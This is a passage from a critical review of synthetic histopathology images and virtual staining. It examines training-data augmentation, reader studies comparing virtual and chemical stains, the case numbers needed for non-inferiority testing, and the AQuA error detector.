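Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PathoPainter*, try to keep each label accurate by changing only the tumour in each image. Their model erases the tumour from a real tile and paints a new one into the same area, imitating a similar tumour from another image. The original tumour outline should therefore still fit. The rival method STEDM generates the whole tile, and in the example Liu and colleagues show, the result does not match its mask.

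They trained a program to outline tumours using a few real slides, then added generated images from each method to the training set. The scores are intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both the program's outline and the true one as a percentage of the area inside either.

| Tissue | Real slides | Real only | With STEDM | With PathoPainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer | 8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
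| Early breast cancer | 20 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
| Skin tumours in dogs | 7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.1 |
| Skin tumours in dogs | 14 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 10 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 20 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 77.7 |

PathoPainter raised every score by 1 to 2 points. STEDM lowered one score and hardly changed the others. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to inaccurate layouts, but it was only 0.35 points and could be chance, since they report how much scores varied between test samples, not between training runs. The table also shows that adding real slides helped more than adding generated images. Going from 8 to 20 slides of early breast cancer, or doubling the number for the other two tissues, raised scores by 2.5 to 4.7 points without any generated images.

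PathoPainter's gain also depended on a filter. Training ignored any painted tumour pixel that a program trained on real slides failed to recognise as tumour. Without the filter, the score on eight breast cancer slides was 61.6, below the 62.3 from real slides alone. The filter presumably removes badly painted tumours, but it must also remove well-painted ones that the existing program can't recognise, which are the most useful for training.

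Gains are largest when there are very few real training images. *A Generative Foundation Model for Multimodal Histopathology* reports an improvement of 47.2% in classifying PanNuke images when only ten real examples of each class were available. With larger sets the effect is usually slight. In *GWDM* (2026), adding 50,000 generated images raised one program's Dice score for outlining five types of breast tissue from 0.738 to 0.745.

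### Variety and realism

When generated images are used for training, variety may matter more than whether each one looks perfect. Kahaki, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation*. They did the work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, but the paper does not state the agency's official position. They trained one diffusion model on each of four public collections to generate H&E images from nuclei masks. They saved each model at an early stage, when its images had a blue cast and poor texture, and at a later stage, when the colours were more realistic.

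Kahaki and colleagues measured realism with FID and variety with the Inception Score. The Inception Score compares a network's summary of each image with the average summary, and equals 1 if all the images are alike. It was exactly the same for the early and late images in all four collections when computed with the usual network, which is trained on photographs, so the researchers also computed both scores with networks trained on pathology slides.

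They then trained a program called HoVerNet to outline nuclei and calculated how strongly each score correlated with HoVerNet's results on real images. AJI+ measures overlap nucleus by nucleus, so merging two neighbouring nuclei lowers it.

| Score for the generated images | Correlation with AJI+ | Correlation with Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Variety (Inception Score, pathology networks) | 0.61 | 0.56 |
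| Realism (FID, pathology networks) | −0.47 | −0.56 |
| Variety (Inception Score, photograph network) | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Variety (recall, the share of real images with a close generated match) | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The correlations for FID are negative because a lower FID is better. Kahaki and colleagues conclude that variety tracked performance more closely than realism did. That is true for AJI+, but variety and realism correlated equally strongly with Dice, and recall, another measure of variety, barely correlated with either score. Their p-values correspond to only 16 data points. With that few, a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.85, and the difference between 0.61 and 0.47 could easily be chance. The points also come from only four collections, so the scores may partly reflect how difficult each collection was. The study is a reason to measure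 variety, but it is weak evidence that variety matters more than realism.

The generated images themselves helped only a little.

| Collection | Real training images | Dice, real only | Dice, with as many generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoNuSeg (several organs) | 16 | 0.779 | 0.791 |
| TNBC (breast cancer) | 22 | 0.759 | 0.767 |
| 2018 Data Science Bowl | 108 | 0.742 | 0.788 |
| PanNuke | 827 | 0.836 | 0.838 |

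Kahaki and colleagues say the gains on the last three did not reach statistical significance.

### When a virtual stain helps a program

Software can also take a virtual stain as its input, since nuclei may be easier to find once they are coloured. Sengupta and colleagues tested when this is worth doing, using cells of the cancer line SW480 cultured on glass rather than patient tissue. They made a phase image by measuring how much each cell delayed the light passing through it, then stained the same cells with fluorescent markers. They trained two networks to compute the fluorescence from the phase image. One was pix2pixHD, a high-resolution version of pix2pix, and the other was EfficientUNet7, which had no discriminator.

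The first task was to outline nuclei. Sengupta and colleagues trained five programs of increasing size on 15,000 tiles, using phase images, virtual stains or real fluorescence as the input. They then varied the number of training tiles for the largest program from 100 to 15,000. The second task was to tell untreated cells from cells treated for 20 days with the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil. They trained five classifiers, ranging from a network with one convolutional layer to the 101-layer ResNet101, on between 100 and 10,000 images.

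| Task | Small network or few training images | Large network and many training images |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining nuclei | Virtual stain better than phase image | No difference |
| Recognising treated cells | Virtual stain better than phase image | Phase image better |

Small networks that received phase images mostly found the bright nuclei of dividing cells and outlined the others poorly. The virtual stain helped them find the rest. Large networks learned to find all the nuclei from the phase images, so the virtual stain added nothing. On the second task it made the results worse, and Sengupta and colleagues think this is because the virtual images had lost fine texture. Those images had an SSIM of about 0.97, so the problem did not show up in the usual scores. Virtual staining also merged some neighbouring cells, and programs that used it outlined nuclei less accurately than programs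 that used the real fluorescence.

The advantage with few training images should be treated with caution, because the virtual staining networks had already learned from 16,000 pairs of phase and fluorescence images, while the program working directly from phase images had only 100 labelled tiles. Software had made the labels automatically from the fluorescence, so a laboratory with those pairs could also have had 16,000 labelled tiles. The comparison may be fairer in patient tissue, because a laboratory can stain many slides for which no pathologist has time to draw outlines.

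Other features of the design could have affected the results. The researchers cut 20,000 tiles at random from images 19,000 pixels wide, enough to cover one such image more than three times. Unless they set areas aside for testing, some test tiles would show the same cells as training tiles. They also photographed the treated cells 20 days after the untreated ones, and a large classifier could have learned differences between the two sessions that virtual staining happened to remove.

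Sengupta and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for other kinds of virtual staining, since no processing can add information to an image. But that principle doesn't determine how large a network or training set has to be before a virtual stain stops helping. Tissue is much more complicated than a layer of cultured cells, so it could take a much larger network or training set to reach that point.

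### Replacing real images altogether

In *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology*, Alfasly, Uegami and colleagues (2025) want to replace patient data completely with generated images. A program they trained only on generated tiles outlined tissue on real test images with an IoU of 0.71 for lymph nodes and 0.95 for prostate, compared with 0.72 and 0.96 after training on real tiles. *Deep learning-based image analysis in muscle histopathology using photo-realistic synthetic data* reports that a program outlined muscle fibres about as well after training on synthetic images as after training on real ones, and significantly better on a second real dataset.

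These results are unusual. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies of medical imaging other than microscopy. Training on synthetic images alone lowered Dice scores by a median of 10.2%, while adding them to real images raised the scores by 1.2%. They judged only 38% of the studies to be at low risk of bias.

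Replacing real images with generated ones also doesn't remove the need for patient tissue. Alfasly and colleagues' generator needed annotated slides for training, and it uses a small crop of real tissue to guide each image. Xu and colleagues write that diffusion models are more likely than GANs to memorise their training images. A hospital that shares generated tiles to protect privacy would need to check that none of them reproduces a patient's tissue.

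### Copied bias, missing forms and leaked patients

A generator copies the faults of its training images. *Agent-Driven Generative Priors for Pathology Image Synthesis and Segmentation* (2026) notes that developers rarely filter those images strictly, and that poor ones introduce errors that can leave key structures out of the output. The generator also copies the mix of patients in its training images. If it learned from 30 cases of a rare tumour, it can produce thousands of images of that tumour, but it has no information about forms that were absent from those 30 cases. Alfasly and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss features that occur in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

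Filling up a rare class with generated images can create a new bias, because a classifier may learn to recognise the generator instead of the disease. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) gives this as a reason why synthetic scans sometimes make a classifier worse, a risk that grows with their share of the training images. In *Enhancing Melanoma Diagnosis in Histopathology with Deep Learning and Synthetic Data Augmentation*, generated images enlarged the smaller class, harmless moles. Mixing real and generated images was not consistently better than using real images alone, but in the best configuration missed melanomas fell from 17 to 12. That could be a real improvement, or the classifier could have come to associate traces of the generator with moles and so called more real slides melanoma because they lacked those traces. The specificity of 97% suggests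 that any such effect was small.

Testing on real slides guards against many of these problems, provided that the slides come from patients whose tissue was not used to train the generator. If the generator was trained on some of a patient's tiles and the software is then tested on others, the software has learned indirectly from a patient it is tested on. Nisar and colleagues divided their data by patient. Kahaki and colleagues describe generating images from the masks of the test tiles, but they also say that they kept the training data separate, so it is unclear whether any of those images were used for training. If some were, HoVerNet would have learned from the exact arrangements of nuclei that it later had to outline.

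### From training errors to the finished tool

Random errors in training images often do little harm. If a generator misplaces 30 of 200 lymphocytes at random, 85% of the cells that look like lymphocytes still have the right label. A program that learns the most likely label for each appearance will classify all of them as lymphocytes.

Systematic errors are different, because more images from the same generator reinforce them. Suppose a generator draws a lymphocyte wherever the mask marks a plasma cell, another type of immune cell, and the tissue has two plasma cells for every lymphocyte. Two-thirds of the cells that look like lymphocytes will then have the label "plasma cell", and the program will learn to label lymphocytes as plasma cells. Testing the program on real slides would expose the mistake.

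A test is much less likely to expose an error that affects only a rare type of cell. If a program would otherwise find 90% of the nuclei in a test set, missing every nucleus of a type that makes up 1% of the set lowers its overall score by less than one percentage point. The missed cells could be the dividing ones used to grade a tumour. Developers can look for such errors by reporting results separately for each cell type and each hospital, but they have the fewest real examples of rare types to test on.

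Errors in the training images can therefore be assumed harmless only for the kinds of cases that the real test slides cover. A tool that computes a virtual stain for every new slide is also affected by the generator's errors each time it is used. Even with Nisar and colleagues' improved network, the program used to detect glomeruli in CD68 slides converted to virtual PAS had an F1 score of 0.69, so a hospital using it would miss glomeruli or count false ones.

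## What pathologists conclude from virtual slides

Developers can measure a program's mistakes by running it on real slides with known answers. When a pathologist reads a virtual slide, the mistake that matters is a wrong diagnosis, and researchers measure how often that happens with a reader study. They have pathologists examine virtual and chemically stained slides from the same patients, usually without knowing which is which, and compare the conclusions. Studies of virtual staining have used anywhere from 12 cases to several hundred, and in some, pathologists judged only how good the stain looked.

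### How a reader study should work

The virtual and chemically stained slides should show the same tissue section, which label-free methods allow. If researchers stained a neighbouring section instead, a tiny tumour might appear in only one slide, and they would wrongly attribute this difference in the tissue to the network.

The pathologists should not know which slides are virtual or recognise a patient's tissue when they see it again. Because an unusual outline is easy to remember, researchers not only remove the labels but also rotate the images, hide the background and shuffle the order. Each pathologist reads every case twice, once with each stain. Pathologists who remember the first slide tend to repeat their first answer, which makes the stains appear to agree better than they do, so researchers leave a washout period of several weeks between the readings. Ideally, half of the cases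 appear first as virtual slides and half as chemical ones, so that any remaining memory doesn't bias the comparison towards either stain.

Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings of the same slide, in about 4% of cases according to research that de Haan and colleagues cite. If virtual and chemical readings differ in 6% of cases, most of that difference could be ordinary inconsistency. Researchers can check this only by having the pathologists read the chemical slides twice as well. They can also establish a reference diagnosis from other evidence and count how often each kind of slide leads to a different one. The most important differences to count are major discordances, which are large enough to change the patient's treatment.

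Finally, researchers have to decide before the study how many extra errors they would accept from the virtual slides. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin, and the virtual stain passes only if the whole confidence interval for the extra errors lies below it.

Suppose pathologists make major errors on 8 of 200 chemical slides (4%) and 14 of 200 virtual ones (7%), and the margin is 4 percentage points. The 3-point difference is below the margin and isn't statistically significant, but if the readings are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 points. The virtual stain fails the test because it could be causing an extra error in 7 of every 100 patients, which is more than the margin allows. A researcher could describe the same data as showing "no significant difference", which sounds like a success. Small studies usually find no significant difference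 because they have too few cases to detect one.

### Rating the stain and diagnosing the patient

Many studies of virtual slides don't test diagnosis. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted multi-model pathological diagnosis of breast cancer*, showed five breast pathologists 18 pairs of virtual and chemical H&E images in mixed order. The pathologists scored the nuclei, the cytoplasm, the material between the cells and the overall stain from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). The virtual image's overall score was at least as high as the chemical one's in 82.2% of comparisons and lower in the other 17.8%. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in any score and took this to confirm "clinical equivalence". But the pathologists made no diagnoses in this test, so a clear image that misrepresented the tissue could still have scored 4 on every scale.

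The same gap appears in *Deep Learning-Enabled Virtual Multiplexed Immunostaining of Label-Free Tissue for Vascular Invasion Assessment*, which concerns thyroid cancer. The cancer is more likely to spread when tumour cells have entered a blood vessel, and the doctor may then choose more aggressive treatment. Pathologists look for this with two antibodies. ERG marks the cells that line vessels, and PanCK marks epithelial cells, including the tumour's. Three pathologists rated 85 pairs of virtual and chemical images from 12 small tissue cores, and a fourth settled ties. They judged whether the colour lay in the nucleus or the cytoplasm, how strong it was, whether it marked the intended cells, and whether it marked others. The virtual images did about as well as the chemical ones.

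None of those questions was about whether a tumour had invaded a vessel. Outside the blinded comparison, one pathologist used the virtual images to find an invaded vessel in a core from a patient whose cancer had spread. The researchers say the cores contained too few invaded vessels to judge whole cases. They also report that certain small veins have plump lining cells that look like epithelium, and that the virtual PanCK stain sometimes coloured these cells as epithelial. A pathologist could mistake them for tumour inside a vessel. The researchers found this error only in isolated spots, but 12 cores are too few to show how rare it is in whole tumours.

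Pathologists' ratings of slides can also be a poor guide to the diagnoses they make from them. In *Label-Free Virtual HER2 Immunohistochemical Staining of Breast Tissue using Deep Learning*, two of the three pathologists rated the chemical slides significantly better for freedom from background colour, yet the pathologists scored HER2 correctly slightly more often from the virtual slides. In *Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies*, pathologists rated the virtual H&E of lung tissue significantly higher than the chemical H&E, but their diagnoses from the two sets of slides did not always match. A hospital therefore needs to look at diagnoses rather than ratings to judge whether virtual slides are safe to diagnose from.

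### Skin cancer

Ecclestone, Tweel and colleagues (2026) collected diagnoses in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Virtual Histopathology*. Their method fires ultraviolet laser pulses at unstained tissue and records the light and heat each pulse produces. A pix2pix network turns these measurements into an H&E image. They tested the method on 16 skin specimens: eight squamous cell carcinomas, five basal cell carcinomas and three samples without cancer. They trained two copies of the network, each on about half of the slides, and used each only on the slides it had not been trained on. Then they stained the same 16 sections with H&E.

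Seven dermatopathologists, who specialise in diagnosing skin disease under the microscope, read all 32 images. The researchers rotated the images, removed the backgrounds and left out the coloured ink that marks a specimen's edges, because matching ink would have revealed which images were pairs.

| | Virtual H&E | Chemical H&E |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that differed from the reference | 5 of 112 | 8 of 112 |
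| Cancers recognised as cancer | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Cancer-free samples recognised as such | 95.2% | 85.7% |

Pathologists gave a specimen the same diagnosis on both kinds of slide in 107 of 112 comparisons. The majority diagnosis also matched for all 16 specimens.

These results are good for so small a test, but the design probably inflated them. Ecclestone and colleagues describe no washout period between readings. They kept the two images of a specimen at least seven images apart, and a pathologist could view that many in one sitting. The order was also uneven, with the chemical slide first for 10 of the 16 specimens. A pathologist who recognised a specimen the second time could have repeated the earlier answer.

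Pathologists graded how closely each squamous cell carcinoma still resembled normal skin, and they agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict. Yet individual pathologists gave the same grade to the virtual and chemically stained images in 51 of 56 pairs. The researchers see this as a sign that each pathologist reads both kinds of slide in the same way. The same pattern would appear if pathologists remembered their earlier grades, or if they habitually called nearly every such tumour "well differentiated". A second reading of the chemical slides some weeks later would have helped to separate these explanations.

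The reference diagnosis is also weak. The researchers chose specimens with confirmed diagnoses but scored each pathologist against the group's most common answer. One basal cell carcinoma split the group four to three on both images, and the researchers settled it afterwards by consensus. That specimen accounts for six of the 13 errors. If a virtual slide misled most readers in the same way, the reference could contain the same mistake.

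The pathologists also judged whether the cancer reached the edge of the specimen, which can mean the surgeon left some of it behind. Their answers matched for 79 of 86 pairs of images. Without repeat readings of the chemical slides, we cannot tell how many of the seven mismatches came from the virtual stain. Ecclestone and colleagues call their study preliminary and say clinical use would require training and testing on orders of magnitude more samples.

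### Rejection of transplanted organs

Unlike the skin study, the transplant study had a washout period. Its pathologists rated stain quality in two batches three weeks apart, and each case appeared as a virtual slide in one batch and as a chemically stained slide of the same section in the other. The ratings covered 27 lung patients and 33 heart patients who were not in the networks' training data.

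The diagnostic part was smaller. The researchers dropped four lung and five heart cases because the biopsies contained fewer than three pieces of tissue, too few to diagnose rejection under international guidelines. That left 23 lung and 28 heart cases. Three pathologists decided whether each case showed rejection, and a fourth voted whenever they disagreed. If the vote ended two to two on either kind of slide, the researchers excluded the case from the main comparison, which then had 17 lung and 24 heart cases.

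| | Cases read | Cases counted | Same diagnosis from both slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 23 | 17 | 14 (82.4%) |
| Heart | 28 | 24 | 22 (91.7%) |

The excluded cases were the hard ones, since a tie means that four specialists could not settle on an answer. Agreement for lung would be 14 of 23 (61%) if the two slides had led to different diagnoses in every excluded case, and 20 of 23 (87%) if they had led to the same diagnosis in every one. Letting the two senior pathologists break ties settled only one more case for each organ and hardly changed the percentages.

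With matches in 14 of the 17 cases that counted, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 57% to 96%. The result for hearts is more precise, but high agreement was easier to achieve because most of the hearts showed no rejection. If 21 of 24 hearts were free of it, a pathologist who never diagnosed rejection would agree with the chemical slides in 21 cases, or 88%. The researchers acknowledge that they had few cases of rejection and plan to collect more.

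The researchers defended the virtual stain by arguing that pathologists disagree about such biopsies anyway. They could have tested this by asking the same panel to diagnose from the chemical slides twice. If the two sets of diagnoses had matched in 82% of lung cases, the virtual stain would have done as well as could be expected, but if they had matched in 95%, the virtual stain would have changed about one diagnosis in eight.

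### Virtual stains added to the H&E slide

When a virtual stain is meant to supplement a real H&E slide, researchers need to test whether adding it improves the diagnosis and whether it helps as much as the real version of that stain would. De Haan and colleagues tested both with biopsies from 58 patients with various kidney diseases.

Three pathologists first diagnosed every case from H&E alone. More than three weeks later, they diagnosed each case again from the same H&E slide plus virtual PAS, trichrome and Jones silver stains. After another gap of more than three weeks, they used H&E with the chemical versions of these stains. A fourth pathologist compared each later diagnosis with the first, taking the official diagnosis as correct, and marked it as improved, concordant or discordant. The official diagnosis also drew on electron microscopy and immunofluorescence, which the readers did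 not see.

| Compared with H&E alone | With virtual stains | With chemical stains |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 39 of 174 (22%) | 45 of 174 (26%) |
| Concordant | 115 of 174 (66%) | 116 of 174 (67%) |
| Discordant | 20 of 174 (11%) | 13 of 174 (7%) |

The third round makes this study more informative than most. Chemical stains also produced 13 discordant diagnoses, so the 20 produced with virtual stains cannot all be blamed on virtual staining. The virtual stains therefore did most of what the chemical ones did. In one case, two pathologists recognised membranous nephropathy, a disease that thickens the kidney's filters, only after seeing the virtual Jones stain.

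Some of the discordant diagnoses came from errors in the virtual images. In a patient with thrombotic microangiopathy, a disease in which clots block small vessels, the clots came out grey-yellow on the virtual PAS slide instead of pink-red. In a patient with amyloidosis, the amyloid deposits were too dark on the virtual Jones slide. Two of the three pathologists still reached a concordant diagnosis in each case. The researchers attribute other discordances to the pathologists' own mistakes.

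De Haan and colleagues found that all three pathologists did better with the chemical stains, but that the differences were not statistically significant. Their preprint, *Deep learning-based transformation of the H&E stain into special stains*, sets "lack of inferiority" as the standard, which their test does not establish. If the 174 readings are treated as independent, virtual stains added 4 percentage points of discordance, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 10. The order of the rounds may also have favoured the chemical stains, since the pathologists had already seen each H&E slide twice. The chemical stains also came from sections at other depths in the tissue, so they did not show quite the same structures.

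Lei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided and MIL-constrained CycleGAN*, tested virtual IHC as an aid for grading cervical biopsies. Pathologists grade abnormal growth in the lining of the cervix from CIN1 to CIN3, and the grade helps a doctor decide between monitoring and surgery. Pathologists often disagree about CIN2. Antibody stains for Ki-67 and for p16, a protein that accumulates in cells transformed by high-risk papillomaviruses, help with grading. Two pathologists, with 10 and 15 years of experience, graded the same slides from H&E alone and from H&E with virtual p16 and Ki-67. With the virtual stains, their accuracy rose from 0.682 to 0.746 and their sensitivity from 0.648 to 0.715.

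This improvement is hard to interpret because Lei and colleagues do not report how many cases the pathologists read. Their dataset had 80 patients from one hospital, with a fifth of them in the test set. If the pathologists read those 16 patients, the gain would be about two more correct answers out of 32. The researchers randomised the order of the cases but report no washout period. The pathologists could also see whether they had the virtual stains, and a pathologist who expects help may look harder.

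The study also had no round with chemical p16 and Ki-67 slides, so it's unclear how much of their benefit the virtual stains provided. It would be nearly all of the benefit if the chemical stains would have raised accuracy to 0.76, but less than half if they would have raised it to 0.95. The kidney study included this comparison for its own stains, but its result can't be carried over to IHC, where the H&E image may contain much less of the information.

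### HER2 scores and Gleason grades

In the HER2 study, virtual slides made from unstained tissue replaced the chemical IHC stain. Three breast pathologists scored 12 virtual slides and 12 chemical slides of the same sections, with three patients at each score from 0 to 3+. Their scores matched the reference score in 22 of 36 virtual readings and 19 of 36 chemical readings.

The virtual slides did no worse than the chemical ones, but the pathologists scored the chemical slides correctly only 53% of the time. One reason may be that the researchers included as many uncertain cases as clear ones. When pathologists make so many errors with both kinds of slide, a study needs many patients to show whether one is worse. Even if all 36 readings were independent, the true difference could range from 14 percentage points in favour of the chemical stain to 31 in favour of the virtual one. The real uncertainty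 is greater because three pathologists scored the same 12 slides, so the readings are not independent.

*Clinical-Grade Validation of an Autofluorescence Virtual Staining System with Human Experts* (Wong, McNeil and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger study by researchers at Google, its health-technology offshoot Verily, and Leica Biosystems, which makes pathology equipment. They used the autofluorescence of unstained prostate biopsies to compute an H&E stain for Gleason grading and a PIN-4 stain. PIN-4 is a mixture of three antibodies that helps pathologists recognise intraductal carcinoma, a form of prostate cancer with a poor outlook.

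Twelve urological pathologists took part, and the test set had 421 cases. They waited at least four weeks between viewing the virtual and the chemical version of a case. Gleason grading is subjective, and Wong and colleagues put the disagreement between pathologists at 30–50%. They therefore had two specialists read each biopsy independently, with a third to break ties, and used the majority as the reference. Wong and colleagues also ran an existing grading program, trained only on real slides from another collection, on both the virtual and the chemical H&E. They had no such program for PIN-4, so they measured how much chemical stains on neighbouring sections differ and used that as the benchmark for the virtual stain.

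They planned the comparison as a non-inferiority test and concluded that the virtual images are suitable for diagnosis by specialists. That test, the number of cases and the long washout make the design much stronger than those of the smaller studies. The conclusion applies to prostate biopsies from one laboratory, read by specialists in that organ. General pathologists, who grade less consistently, might not do as well with either stain.

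### How many cases a study needs

The majority diagnosis in the skin study was the same from virtual and chemical slides in all 16 cases. It is tempting to read this as an error rate close to zero, but a fairly bad method can get through 16 cases without an error. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is:

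p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 cases, this is close to 3/n.

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still compatible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

So a method that gets one patient in six wrong could still have made no errors in 16 cases. Thirteen of those cases were cancers, and a method that misses one cancer in five could still have detected all 13. Only three samples had no cancer, so the study provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

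Adding more pathologists does not solve this problem, because they tend to misread the same slides, as they did with the basal cell carcinoma that caused six of the 13 errors. Seven pathologists reading 16 specimens give 112 readings, but 112 readings without an error would put the bound at 2.6% only if they were independent. Extra readers help measure how much pathologists differ, but measuring how often the network meets tissue that it draws wrongly requires more patients.

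One point of comparison is the College of American Pathologists' guidance for laboratories that want to diagnose from scanned slides instead of through a microscope. Laboratories should check at least 60 cases for one use, such as routine H&E, and another 20 for an additional use, such as IHC. Pathologists should read each case both ways, at least two weeks apart, and the laboratory should look for the cause if agreement falls below 95%.

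The skin, HER2 and transplant studies all fall short of 60 cases, and the kidney study comes close with 58. Even 60 cases is a small sample. A laboratory that finds three disagreements in 60 has reached 95% agreement, but the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 12%. That may be acceptable for scanning, because a scan is a photograph of the same slide the pathologist would otherwise view under the microscope, and the laboratory is only checking that its own equipment and staff can work with it. A virtual stain can show structures that the tissue lacks, so the same number of cases gives much weaker protection.

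A proper test of non-inferiority needs hundreds of cases. Suppose pathologists make major errors in 5% of cases with either kind of slide, and the researchers accept a margin of 4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of showing that the virtual stain is no worse by more than that margin, they would need about 470 independent readings of each kind. They would need fewer if errors on the two slides of a case tended to occur together. The prostate study, with 421 cases, is about the right size, while the others are several times too small.

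### Who ran the studies, and on which patients

The developers of a virtual stain usually test it themselves. All of the pathologists who diagnosed the transplant biopsies are co-authors of the study, and so are those who judged the thyroid images. One of the transplant pathologists guided the choice of training patients for the networks and then read the test slides. The readers did not know which slides were virtual, so loyalty to the project could not have changed their individual diagnoses. But the developers also chose the patients, removed slides, decided how to treat ties and picked the statistical test, and blinding the readers does not protect those decisions from bias.

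The HER2 researchers excluded many sections because the chemical stain was unacceptable, and the transplant researchers excluded four lung slides from the quality ratings for the same reason. Both groups say this helped the chemical side by removing its worst examples. They are right about the ratings, since pathologists in the transplant study clearly preferred the virtual versions of the four excluded slides. But a section may stain badly because the tissue was crushed, folded or poorly preserved, and a network may have trouble with the same tissue. Excluding such sections also removes a test of the network on the slides where a hospital would most want its help. Wong and colleagues discarded slides with folds, debris or poor staining before training, so their result also describes good slides.

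Most of the studies used slides from a single place. The cervical slides came from one hospital and the thyroid cores from one supplier, and the kidney networks used slides from a few institutions on one model of scanner. The researchers generally admit this and call for tests at more hospitals. This could matter a great deal, since software that found glomeruli on slides from Hanover failed on slides from Spain. The 421 prostate cases are enough to estimate an error rate for that laboratory's slides, but not to predict the rate at another laboratory.

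The choice of diseases matters as much as the number of patients. Ecclestone and colleagues left out melanoma, infections and inflammatory skin disease. They still offered melanoma as a possible answer, and the pathologists chose it wrongly only three times in 224 readings, once from a virtual slide. The virtual images therefore seldom looked like melanoma when there was none, but the study did not test whether a pathologist would recognise a real melanoma from a virtual slide, and missing one could be fatal. In the transplant study, all 18 patients whose hearts supplied the training slides were free of rejection, so the network was trained on no examples of the condition its images were meant to show. It may still have learned to draw lymphocytes from those hearts, and rejection consists largely of lymphocytes in the wrong places. The few rejecting hearts in the test are the only evidence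 that this training was enough.

A study that takes patients as they come may include few or no cases of a rare disease. If a disease appears in one biopsy out of 200, a series of 60 has only a 26% chance of including a case. Wong and colleagues therefore chose patients to include more of the rare diagnoses. Intraductal carcinoma and the two highest grade groups each make up less than 5% of ordinary prostate biopsies, but 20% of the biopsies in their collection had intraductal carcinoma. If the test set of 421 biopsies had the same mix, about 84 had intraductal carcinoma, compared with at most 21 in an ordinary series of that size.

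The overall percentages from a study enriched in this way do not apply to everyday work. Suppose a virtual stain leads to a wrong diagnosis in 10% of patients with intraductal carcinoma and 2% of everyone else. The overall error rate would be 3.6% in the enriched study and about 2.4% in an ordinary hospital, although patients with intraductal carcinoma would face a 10% risk in both. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the errors for each diagnosis separately, along with the number of patients who had it.

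## Whether errors can be caught without a real stain to compare

A pathologist can't use even a large reader study to determine whether a particular virtual slide is wrong. In routine use there is no chemical stain to compare, and a pathologist can't see that lymphocytes are missing if the surrounding tissue looks normal. UCLA's *AI Watching AI* (2025) reports that virtual staining models occasionally make such errors and calls them potentially life-threatening. Several groups have built software that tries to find these errors using only the input image, the virtual stain and the network that made it.

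### AQuA

Huang and colleagues designed AQuA for H&E images computed from the autofluorescence of unstained tissue. It uses two fixed networks. S turns autofluorescence into H&E, and R turns H&E back into autofluorescence. A check runs as follows:

1. AQuA starts with the measured autofluorescence image, x₀, and the virtual H&E image that the laboratory wants to check, y₀.
2. R converts y₀ into a computed autofluorescence image, x₁, and S converts x₁ into another H&E image, y₁. The networks repeat this until there are five images of each kind.
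3. A network pretrained on photographs summarises each image as a list of numbers.
4. Several small classifiers (four for kidney, five for lung) each compute a score from how these lists change along the sequence.
5. AQuA averages the scores and compares the average with a threshold to accept or reject the image. The researchers set the threshold so that it caught every bad image in a separate validation set.

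If the virtual stain has lost some nuclei, the autofluorescence that R computes from it should differ from the measured image where those nuclei were. The UCLA researchers say that repeating the cycle amplifies such inconsistencies. A CycleGAN can pass a round-trip test by hiding information in its output, but this is less of a risk here. The researchers trained S before R and against real stains, so its training did not reward hiding information for R to use.

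A check takes one to two seconds per image. A large scan contains more than 9,000 tiles of 1,024 pixels, so checking them one at a time would take roughly three to five hours. A needle biopsy would take much less time, and a laboratory could run many checks in parallel.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The table gives AQuA's results on virtual slides and on ordinary chemically stained ones.

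| Test | Images | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual H&E, kidney | 988 or about 2,100 | 3 patients | 99.8% |
| Virtual H&E, lung | 2,412 | 1 patient | 97.8% |
| Chemical H&E, lung, from UCLA | 220 | At most 10 patients | 100% |
| Chemical H&E, lung, from 49 sites | 989 | 451 slides | 87.6% |

The paper gives both numbers for the kidney test. The smaller one fits the paper's description of the test, in which 13 versions of the staining network each stained the same 76 pieces of tissue. If that number is right, an accuracy of 99.8% means about two wrong answers. On lung tissue, AQuA missed about five of the 1,072 bad images and wrongly rejected about 48 of the 1,340 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. Those images show only 268 pieces of tissue, all from one patient.

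How Huang and colleagues defined a bad image matters more. They saved copies of the staining network throughout its training. They labelled early copies with a high validation loss "poor" and late copies with a low one "good", and left out copies near the boundary. A pathologist checked this division. The researchers then counted every image from a poor copy as bad and every image from a good copy as acceptable.

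The test therefore measured whether AQuA can tell a half-trained network's output from a finished one's. Poor copies of a network seem to make mistakes almost everywhere. In a separate test on ten copies of the lung network, the average score of two random images from each copy was enough to separate the good copies from the poor ones. A hospital would use a finished network, whose mistakes should be rare and scattered. If such a network erased a cluster of tumour cells from one image in 1,000, that image would be labelled acceptable, and the classifiers would be trained to accept it.

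*Detecting Hallucinations in Virtual Histology with Neural Precursors* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) made the same criticism of AQuA's first version, noting that well-trained networks hallucinate too. The version published in 2025 still uses this kind of label. Oh and colleagues also list the causes of hallucination, and AQuA's tests on virtual stains cover few of them.

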